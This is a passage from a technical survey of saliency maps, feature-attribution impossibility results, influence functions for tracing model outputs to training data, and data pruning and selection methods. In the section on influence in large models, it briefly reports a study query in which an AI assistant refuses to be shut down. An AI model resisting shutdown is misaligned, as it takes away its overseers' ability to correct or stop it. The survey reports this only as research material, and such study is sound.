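Doctors and engineers would most like a saliency map to warn them when a model relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray instead of the bones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on such cues by adding a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the model's answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

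The maps highlighted a visible tag in models that relied on it, but also in models that did not. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the map marks only the tag, the gradient scored 0.65 for the hand model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that did not. For the dog models, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76 respectively. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model was using it. None of the methods worked for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

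The study then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, people who saw saliency maps gave a median rating of 3 to the model that relied on such a cue and 4 to the one that didn't. People who saw only the predictions gave both models a median of 4. The maps made users slightly more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. With a warning, people who saw saliency maps still gave the model that relied on the cue a median of 3. Only TCAV, which measures a model's reliance on a concept the user names, lowered that median to 2. Lists of influential training examples, covered in the next section, did no better than the maps.

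*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, using a different measure to argue that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues allow that someone who already suspects a visible cue can check for it if they make maps of images that contain the cue and look at the class it points to. Given the false alarms, a sensible follow-up is to remove the cue and see whether the model's answer changes.

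### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of these failures don't depend on the choice of benchmark. Suppose two loan models score applicants by income alone, with a baseline income of 0 and an applicant's income of 1. Between those incomes, model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the total change in score, which is 1 for both models. The attribution therefore can't show whether a small raise would help the applicant, as it would under A, or hurt them, as it would under B.

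The general theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is complete, and it is also linear: if the inputs don't interact, each gets the attribution it would get alone. Integrated gradients qualify, as does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others.
- The possible models include simple functions made of straight pieces that can behave in any given way near the input. Ordinary ReLU networks do.
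- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Take any two ways the model might behave near the input, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the worst-case probabilities of correctly recognising each behaviour. Tossing a coin achieves equality, so the rule is no better than guessing.

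This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the models it depends on. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising one input would raise the output and whether the output depended much on that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance almost everywhere. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some support for reading by region, proving that attribution to groups of inputs can succeed where attribution to single inputs fails.

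The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when changes to the input are small enough, because a gradient measures the effect of such changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input and running the model again. In one of their examples, this method uses about 20,000 runs to detect a dependence on ten watermark pixels more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change.

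### Input attribution in language models

For text, a saliency map scores tokens instead of pixels, and results from images don't always hold. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the randomisation test on BERT, an early transformer, after training it to classify sentences as favourable or unfavourable. The integrated gradients maps changed almost completely, whereas those for images had kept the bird's outline. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores for those numbers cancels most of the pattern that the input contributes.

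Tests on current language models mostly delete or mask tokens without retraining. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, blanks out the top-ranked tokens and measures how far the probability of the answer falls, then keeps only those tokens and measures how much of the probability remains. Its largest model has 32 billion parameters, well short of a frontier model. Repeating Hooker and colleagues' thousands of training runs would be prohibitively expensive even at that size.

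Tests that skip the retraining face the old objection again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that masking gives a model inputs unlike those it trained on, while gradients describe changes much smaller than the ones people care about. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can also score better merely because its version of the test leaves more of the input intact, so the paper makes every method keep the same expected amount. Language models add a difficulty that image classifiers don't have, because they can write something plausible from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited the damage to a model's text from removing the supposedly crucial sentences, for every method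 tested.

Recent results are mixed. On a hate-speech dataset, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the tokens chosen by integrated gradients sharply lowered accuracy. The method picked out explicit slurs and similar keywords but often missed the surrounding words that made a remark hateful, so its explanations were incomplete despite the high score on the masking test.

Models that reason at length before answering pose a further problem, because a word in the question may affect the answer only through the intermediate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through each generated token. Its graphs link tokens, unlike the attribution graphs of circuit research, which link a network's internal features. On two question sets, with models of about 8 billion parameters, the method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons,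 by 11 per cent on average. The gain on mathematics problems was 16 per cent. The method's own developers measured both gains, using deletion tests without retraining.

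## Influence functions from small classifiers to language models, 2017–2026

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if the developer removed one training example or changed its weight. Unlike a saliency map, this estimate has a definite right answer, which researchers can find by deleting the example, retraining the model and measuring the difference. This procedure, called *leave-one-out retraining*, takes one training run per example, so it is practical for small models but rarely for large ones.

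### The formula

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s for simple models, often with only a few dozen data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. Training looks for the parameters *ŵ* that minimise the average loss over *n* examples, *R*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*zᵢ*, *w*). Giving one example *z* a small extra weight ε changes the quantity being minimised to *R*(*w*) + ε*L*(*z*, *w*).

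1. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇*R* + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0 there.
2. If ε is small, the new minimum is a short step Δ away from *ŵ*. Over that step ∇*R* changes by about *H*Δ, where *H*, the *Hessian*, is the table of second derivatives of *R*. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. ∇*R* was zero at *ŵ*, so the equation in step 1 becomes *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
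4. Every example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so deleting *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*.
5. The loss on a test example *t* changes by about ∇*L*(*t*) times Δ.

Together these steps give

change in loss on *t* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive value means that deleting *z* would make the model worse on *t*. The formula measures how closely the gradients of the two examples align, and the inverse Hessian gives extra weight to parameter directions in which the training loss curves little.

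The derivation assumes that *R* is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse, so researchers use *damping*, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

For a model with one parameter, the estimate can be very close to the result of retraining. Suppose the model predicts the same number *w* for every example, with a loss of ½(*z* − *w*)², so that the best *w* is the mean. The training set holds 400 numbers, a hundred each of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the Hessian is 1. Deleting one of the sixes and retraining changes *w* by −3/399, or −0.00752, and the formula gives (3 − 6)/400, or −0.00750. For a test example with the value 5, retraining raises the loss by 0.01507, against an estimate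 of 0.01500. The approximation works when each example is a small part of the data. With only four numbers, one of each, deleting the six and retraining moves *w* from 3 to 2, but the formula predicts 2.25.

### Tests on small classifiers

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its assumptions hold. They trained logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with a convex loss, on 55,000 MNIST digits and picked a test image it misclassified. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely.

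Their second test violated both assumptions. It used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that was still improving slightly after 500,000 training steps. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. For the retraining, they continued from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting afresh. This made the test easier because the formula only describes what happens near those parameters.

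The estimates also helped find errors in data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the 4,147 training emails in a spam dataset, then checked emails in order of each one's influence on its own loss. This found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first. In another test, they removed 20 of the 24 young children from a set of hospital records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children, and for one of these errors, the four remaining children's records were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other. Both tests used logistic regression, so they provide no evidence about deep networks.

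### Deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger and larger networks. They began with Iris, a set of 150 flowers described by four measurements, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the effect of retraining without each one, then compared the two rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a network with one hidden layer, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

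Basu and colleagues found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deep ones, across tests that also included MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, where they used the 50-layer classifier ResNet-50, a poor match is partly due to noise in the retraining results used to check the estimates.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues pursued that suspicion by running the Iris test 50 times. They found no significant effect of width or depth and pointed out that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. However, they also got poor results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the correlation was significant only for a small, fully connected MNIST network and fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

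They argue that the retraining procedure may explain the low scores. Like Koh and Liang, they deleted an example and continued training from the existing parameters. On MNIST, the test loss jumped during this extra training, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where they had computed the influence. The measured "true" effect would then include changes unrelated to the deleted example. This is a reason to distrust low scores, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. The original finding, that influence estimates match retraining, held for convex models and a few very small networks, and nobody in this dispute reproduced it in a large one.

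### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch starts at new random parameters and may end in a different minimum, whereas the formula only considers the area around the trained parameters.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their trained values.
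- Most networks stop training early, so retraining also gives them a chance to learn more from all the other examples.
- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- Programs compute the inverse Hessian only approximately.

They measured each part on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. In most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller.

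Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to another question. Start with the trained network, however unfinished, and reduce the weight of example *z*, while penalising any change in the network's other predictions and any movement of its parameters. The *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF, is the result:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ *D*(*zᵢ*) − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*, *w*) + (λ/2) ‖*w* − *ŵ*‖²

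Here *D*(*zᵢ*) measures how far the prediction on *zᵢ* has moved from the trained network's prediction. In the example with 400 numbers and λ = 0.5, retraining moves *w* by −0.00752, the PBRF by −0.00501 and the damped influence formula by −0.00500. The formula's change is a third smaller than retraining's but almost exactly matches the PBRF's.

The PBRF may be enough for finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for determining whether a model would have learned a skill without certain data, because it keeps the network close to its current parameters and so can't show what the network would have learned instead. The result that holds for ordinary neural networks is therefore weaker than Koh and Liang's original one.

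### Influence in models with billions of parameters

The Hessian of a network with *p* parameters has *p*² entries, which is 61 million for Koh and Liang's logistic regression and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before 2023, the largest network anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to a model with 52 billion, using an approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the activations entering the layer and one from the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small ones have 34 million between them. EK-FAC then corrects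 the amount of curvature in each direction.

The most influential training passages changed with the size of the model. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were unrelated to its subject; one was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. Studying only the small model would have given the wrong impression of how the large one generalises. Even in large models, influence still dropped almost to zero when a training passage reversed the order of the query's key phrases.

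Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, but did not settle how well the PBRF describes the effects of real training. They also searched only part of the training data and used only some of each model's parameters. They showed that the calculation is possible at 52 billion parameters, but not that deleting the passages they identified as influential would change the model's answer.

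Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare factual recall with simple mathematics in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored how much each of 5 million training documents influenced its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. They almost never included the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others, and the most influential documents often showed the method in code or formulas.

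That contrast between facts and mathematics held at both model sizes. The drop from 55 to 30 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it is a difference of 22 questions against 12, and only 16 of the factual questions were the same for both models. Ruis and colleagues also ran a retraining check, though on fine-tuning data. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random documents or those with the most similar gradients.

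### Influence against keyword search

Keyword search is a strong baseline for tracing a fact to its source. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, doesn't use the language model. It ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, giving rare words more weight.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared BM25 with two gradient methods, TRAK and their own TrackStar, on a model with 8 billion parameters. TRAK compresses each example's gradient by random projection and estimates the Hessian from the compressed gradients. TrackStar also scales all gradients to the same length, so that long passages don't dominate, and discounts whatever the test questions have in common. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank,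 which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first sentence that states the fact, so a perfect method scores 1. They also measured the average rise in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a top-ranked sentence.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 |
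| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 |

BM25 was better at finding sentences that state a fact, and TrackStar was better at finding sentences that change the model's predictions when it is trained on them. The results were similar when the search covered the model's entire training set of 365 million passages. The test of influence favours gradient methods, though, because it measures the effect of one extra training step, which is very close to what a gradient measures. It also shows the effect of training on a sentence again at the end, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it.

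TRAK clearly failed to transfer. Chang and colleagues got a score of 0.401 when they tested it with 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier papers had, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences as candidates. Scaling gradients to the same length fixed much of the problem. In a simple gradient method, that change alone raised the score from 0.064 to 0.266.

BM25's advantage may come from questions that repeat the wording of their sources. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this overlap by replacing names in the supporting documents, for example Microsoft with Google, so that the documents taught a consistent falsehood. The table gives the share of supporting documents that each method ranked in its top 50.

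| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – |

The gain over BM25 was as large in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as in the 1-billion-parameter one, but the gain over comparing activations, which takes about half as much compute, shrank from 0.032 to 0.001. Another gradient method, which takes plain products of gradients without scaling them to equal length, found fewer supporting documents than BM25 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

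Jiao and colleagues also hid fewer than 100 toxic examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EK-FAC with Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.609 at finding them. Its score fell to 0.334 when the harmless set included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the toxic examples in style. WildGuard, a ready-made classifier for harmful text, scored 0.827 and 0.817 on the same two tests. Simple baselines again matched or beat the gradient methods at choosing training data.

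### Facts that appear many times

Training text from the web may state a well-known fact in dozens of places. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this repetition by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. One kind of fact was the value that a made-up function always returns, which the model could only have learned from the fine-tuning documents. For a fact taught by *N* documents, they measured the share of those documents that an attribution method ranked in its top *N*.

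With one document per fact, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC scored 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC fell to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues added documents that were worded like the test questions but described other functions, TRAK scored zero regardless of how many documents taught each fact. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two choices that most gradient methods share. A document's score averages over all its tokens, though only a few carry the fact. And the usual loss, −ln *p*, has a very small gradient on tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. They replaced it with the *negative log-odds*, −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The two gradients point the same way but differ in size:

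∇(−ln *p*) = (1 − *p*) ∇(−ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)])

At *p* = 0.5 the usual gradient is half as large as the new one, and at *p* = 0.99 it is a hundredth as large. Once a model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it barely count towards the usual score. Repetition probably makes this worse by pushing *p* closer to 1.

The table shows how each change affects plain gradient products in a test with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included.

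| | Average over all tokens | Average over the top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Making both changes improved six methods by between 35 and 72 percentage points on average. On an older benchmark of Wikipedia facts, Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With documents ranked by TRAK, the new loss increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent. With EK-FAC, both changes together increased it from 30 to 46 per cent. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six points in either direction. The gain from the new loss therefore carried over from invented facts to real ones, but most of the gain from selecting tokens did not. As in active learning with unlabelled data, the number of tokens to keep is also hard to choose outside a benchmark, because there are no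 known answers to tune it on.

### Training with and without the evidence

Yu and colleagues studied fine-tuning, whereas Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they studied, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences that their filters had matched to the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is good evidence that the removed sentences had taught the property. Then they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

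Four of the properties were grammatical. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten came from the removed set. The figure was at most 51 per cent for word order in questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negative, and 30 per cent for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". BM25 got 100 per cent on reflexives, where the pronoun is enough to identify the sentence, tied on questions, and did worse on the other two. Many apparent misses were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

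These scores came from a favourable setup, in which Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on a matching incorrect one. Someone investigating a real output rarely has a matching incorrect sentence, and without it the ranking was inadequate for reflexives and negative words. The amount of training text made only a modest difference for three of the four grammar points, but for reflexives the method was clearly more precise in models trained on less text.

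Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences that named both things a fact connects, such as Paris and France, although their filters had also removed sentences that named just one, if that name was not too common. Sentences naming both made up at most 35 per cent of the top ten in a model trained on a general corpus, and 26 per cent in one trained on Wikipedia. Among facts with enough support in the text, removing the evidence lowered accuracy only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent in the first model and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent in the second. For the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top sentences chosen by K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, named only one of the two. Some of these may have helped the model guess, but testing that would require retraining without those particular sentences, and Sindlinger and colleagues removed whole categories instead. They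 also trained only one model per setting, so seed noise could account for some of the differences.

### Cost and current use

Different attribution methods often identify different training documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, activations and shared words agreed little with one another. Agreement varied by task but was consistent across model families and sizes, so results from a small model are a fair guide to which methods can replace each other on a larger one.

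In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts. With OLMo2-1B, a fully open model, BM25 and EK-FAC shared 11 per cent of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance. EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt on 16 old graphics processors. At that rate, searching the 365 million passages in Chang and colleagues' training set would take about five months per prompt. TrackStar avoids repeating the work for each prompt by storing a compressed gradient for every passage, which took 87 terabytes.

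The amount of computation that influence functions require helps explain why practitioners have turned to text matching. OLMoTrace, which links the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter model to its training data of several trillion tokens, finds matching strings and ranks the documents with BM25. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to draw up a shortlist and an influence function to reorder it. In their data, however, a BM25 shortlist of 1,000 documents would have left out 72 per cent of the 100 that EK-FAC ranked highest.

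## Pruning and prioritising training examples, 2018–2024

Influence functions could in principle identify the training examples a model does not need, but applying them to every example in a large dataset takes a lot of computation. Researchers who wanted to train on less data therefore looked for scores that required less computation. Data pruning uses such a score once, before training, to discard part of the dataset, while prioritising uses a score throughout training to choose which examples to update the model on. Both aim to save computation on data that is already labelled.

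### Forgetting scores and EL2N

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgets each training example. A *forgetting event* occurs when the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the previous time the example came up in training. An example's forgetting score is the number of these events in the whole run, or infinity if the network never classifies the example correctly.

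Toneva and colleagues found that 91.7 per cent of MNIST examples and 31.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 examples were never forgotten in any of five training runs, meaning that the network never misclassified them after first getting them right. These were mostly obvious pictures, such as a plane against a clear sky. When the researchers changed the labels of a random 20 per cent of CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images were forgotten most often. Removing the least forgotten images reduced accuracy far less than removing images at random. The drawback is that counting how often each image is forgotten requires a training run, which is the computation that pruning is supposed to reduce.

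Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, found a score that works after a few passes through the data. The *EL2N score* of an example is the average length of the network's error:

EL2N = E ‖*p* − *y*‖

Here *p* is the network's list of class probabilities, *y* is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and E is an average over several networks with different random starting points. Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for fox. If the label is "cat", the error *p* − *y* is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05), and its length is 0.12. If the label is "dog", the length is 1.31, close to the maximum of √2. A high score can therefore mean a difficult picture or a wrong label.

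Paul and colleagues averaged the score over ten networks and discarded the examples with the lowest scores. They could drop half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 with a loss of at most 1 per cent. Scores from one network design also worked for training another. Accuracy dropped sharply under extreme pruning, perhaps because the hardest examples alone leave out whole regions of the data.

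The first version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also reported success with a related score, the size of each example's gradient before any training. Kirsch's replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), confirmed the paper's results overall but not this one, which Kirsch traced to a bug in a software library. Paul and colleagues withdrew the result.

Whether EL2N saves compute depends on how often developers reuse the scores. In a later CIFAR-10 set-up, ten networks each trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) to produce the scores, and the final network trained for 200. Scoring therefore used as much compute as one full training run. Dropping half the images saves half a run each time, so developers recover the compute spent on scoring after two runs and come out ahead only from the third.

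### When to keep the hard examples

That later set-up comes from *Beyond neural scaling laws* by Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), who asked when pruning should work. In ordinary training, test error tends to fall as a power of the amount of data, often with a small exponent. They estimated that reducing error from 3 to 2 per cent might take ten times as much data, and suspected that most of the additional examples were redundant.

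To study this mathematically, they used a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on the sign. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" learns from them. Pruning takes four steps:

1. Train a probe student briefly on all *P* examples.
2. Measure each example's margin, its distance from the probe's boundary between yes and no. A small margin means a hard example.
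3. Keep the fraction *f* with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student on those *fP* examples until it has fully learnt them.

Which examples to keep depends on α = *P*/*N*, the number of examples for each of the perceptron's *N* weights. When α is large, the hard examples are the most useful. In one dimension, for example, a thousand random labelled points locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within about 0.002, but the nearest point on each side would locate it just as well. When α is small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than keeping random ones, and it is better to keep the easy ones, because in many dimensions a few points close to the boundary give little idea of its orientation, while points far from it give a rough one.

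Without pruning, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/α. Keeping a fixed fraction of the hardest examples helps at first, but error eventually returns to the same power law. If that fraction shrinks as the dataset grows, error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. This rate applies only to the examples used in the final training, which come from a much larger pool that still has to be collected and scored.

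The exponential rate also requires an accurate probe. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 per cent.

Sorscher and colleagues then tested the predictions on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the better examples to keep changed from easy to hard as the initial dataset grew, as they had for the perceptron. Error also fell faster than a power law over part of the range they tested on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, error followed a power law again when the pruning scores came from a probe trained for only 4 epochs, but not when the probe was trained for 40. The theoretical finding thus carried over, at least in outline, from the perceptron to image classifiers. In the ImageNet runs, pruned and full datasets got the same number of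 training steps, so pruning saved data but not compute. Preliminary runs with a fixed number of epochs suggested that it could save compute too.

### Ten scores on ImageNet

Most pruning scores had been tried only on small datasets, so Sorscher and colleagues compared ten of them on ImageNet. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's five best guesses. A network trained on all the images scored 90.8 per cent.

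| Share of ImageNet kept | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorisation | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Ensemble active learning | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Forgetting | 90.4 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| Prototypes with labels | 90.1 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Prototypes without labels | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| EL2N, 1 network | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
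| EL2N, 20 networks | 90.3 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 88.7 |
| DDD | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Influence (maximum) | 90.6 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 88.1 |
| Influence (sum) | 89.6 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 88.1 |

Memorisation measures how much the probability of the correct label rises when the example is in the training set, and the two influence scores summarise an example's effect on test images. Ensemble active learning uses the uncertainty of a large group of networks, and DDD counts how many of ten varied networks get an image wrong. Sorscher and colleagues introduced the prototype scores, which group images by their activations in a pretrained network and treat an image as hard if it is far from the centre of its group.

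The best scores could remove about a fifth of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy, compared with half of CIFAR-10. Removing 40 per cent of ImageNet lowered accuracy by at least 1.4 points whichever score was used. DDD and both influence scores each did worse than random selection at three of the four sizes. The memorisation score did well but took too much computation to be practical, while the label-free prototype score did nearly as well with much less.

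Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table mean little, because most entries come from a single training run. EL2N with 20 networks, for instance, appears to improve by 0.7 points when the share of examples kept falls from 80 to 70 per cent. Pruning by any of the scores also made rare classes rarer, and the experiments worked well only with a correction for this.

ImageNet may have fewer redundant examples. Its creators had already filtered out uninformative pictures, and it has about 1,300 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. According to the perceptron theory, a dataset that starts with fewer examples should tolerate less pruning. The broad finding that some examples matter more than others did transfer, and pruning by most scores still beat random selection, but the gain was much smaller.

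### Selecting examples during training

*Online batch selection* scores examples during training, so its scores reflect what the network has learnt so far, unlike scores computed beforehand. At each step, it draws a large batch at random, scores the examples with the current network, and trains on only some of them. Training on an example takes about three times as much compute as scoring it, because scoring needs only a forward pass, which computes the network's output, while training also needs a backward pass.

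Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, introduced *selective backprop*, which runs the backward pass mostly on examples with a high loss. It compares each example's loss with recent losses and trains on the example with probability

(share of recent losses that are lower)^β

where β sets how selective the method is. With β = 1, an example with a typical loss has an even chance, and about half of all examples get through. Jiang and colleagues reported reaching target error rates up to 3.5 times faster than standard training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

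Those datasets have few wrong labels. On noisier data, a high loss often means that the label is wrong and there is nothing useful to learn from the example. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) gave 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 images random labels. A method that picked high-loss examples had a final accuracy of 28 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary training.

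Their alternative, *RHO loss*, short for reducible holdout loss, looks for the example that would most improve the model's predictions on data held out from training. Testing each candidate directly would mean training on it and measuring the effect. By Bayes' rule, the same quantity equals the current model's loss on the candidate minus the loss of a model that has also learnt from the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues simplified the second model to a small *reference model* trained only on the held-out data. The difference between the two losses is the *learnability score*:

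score = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

The following losses are invented to show how it works.

| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mislabelled | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Learnable but not yet learnt | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Selective backprop would favour the mislabelled example, while RHO loss would pick the third example. Simplifying the score changes the selection. On an enlarged version of MNIST, the version that needed the least compute had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the most exact version that could be computed.

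The largest gain was on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them wrongly labelled. RHO loss needed 18 times fewer training steps than random order, averaged over several network designs, and reached 72 per cent accuracy compared with 70. The gain was smaller on clean data. RHO loss reached 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 39 epochs, compared with 79 for random order.

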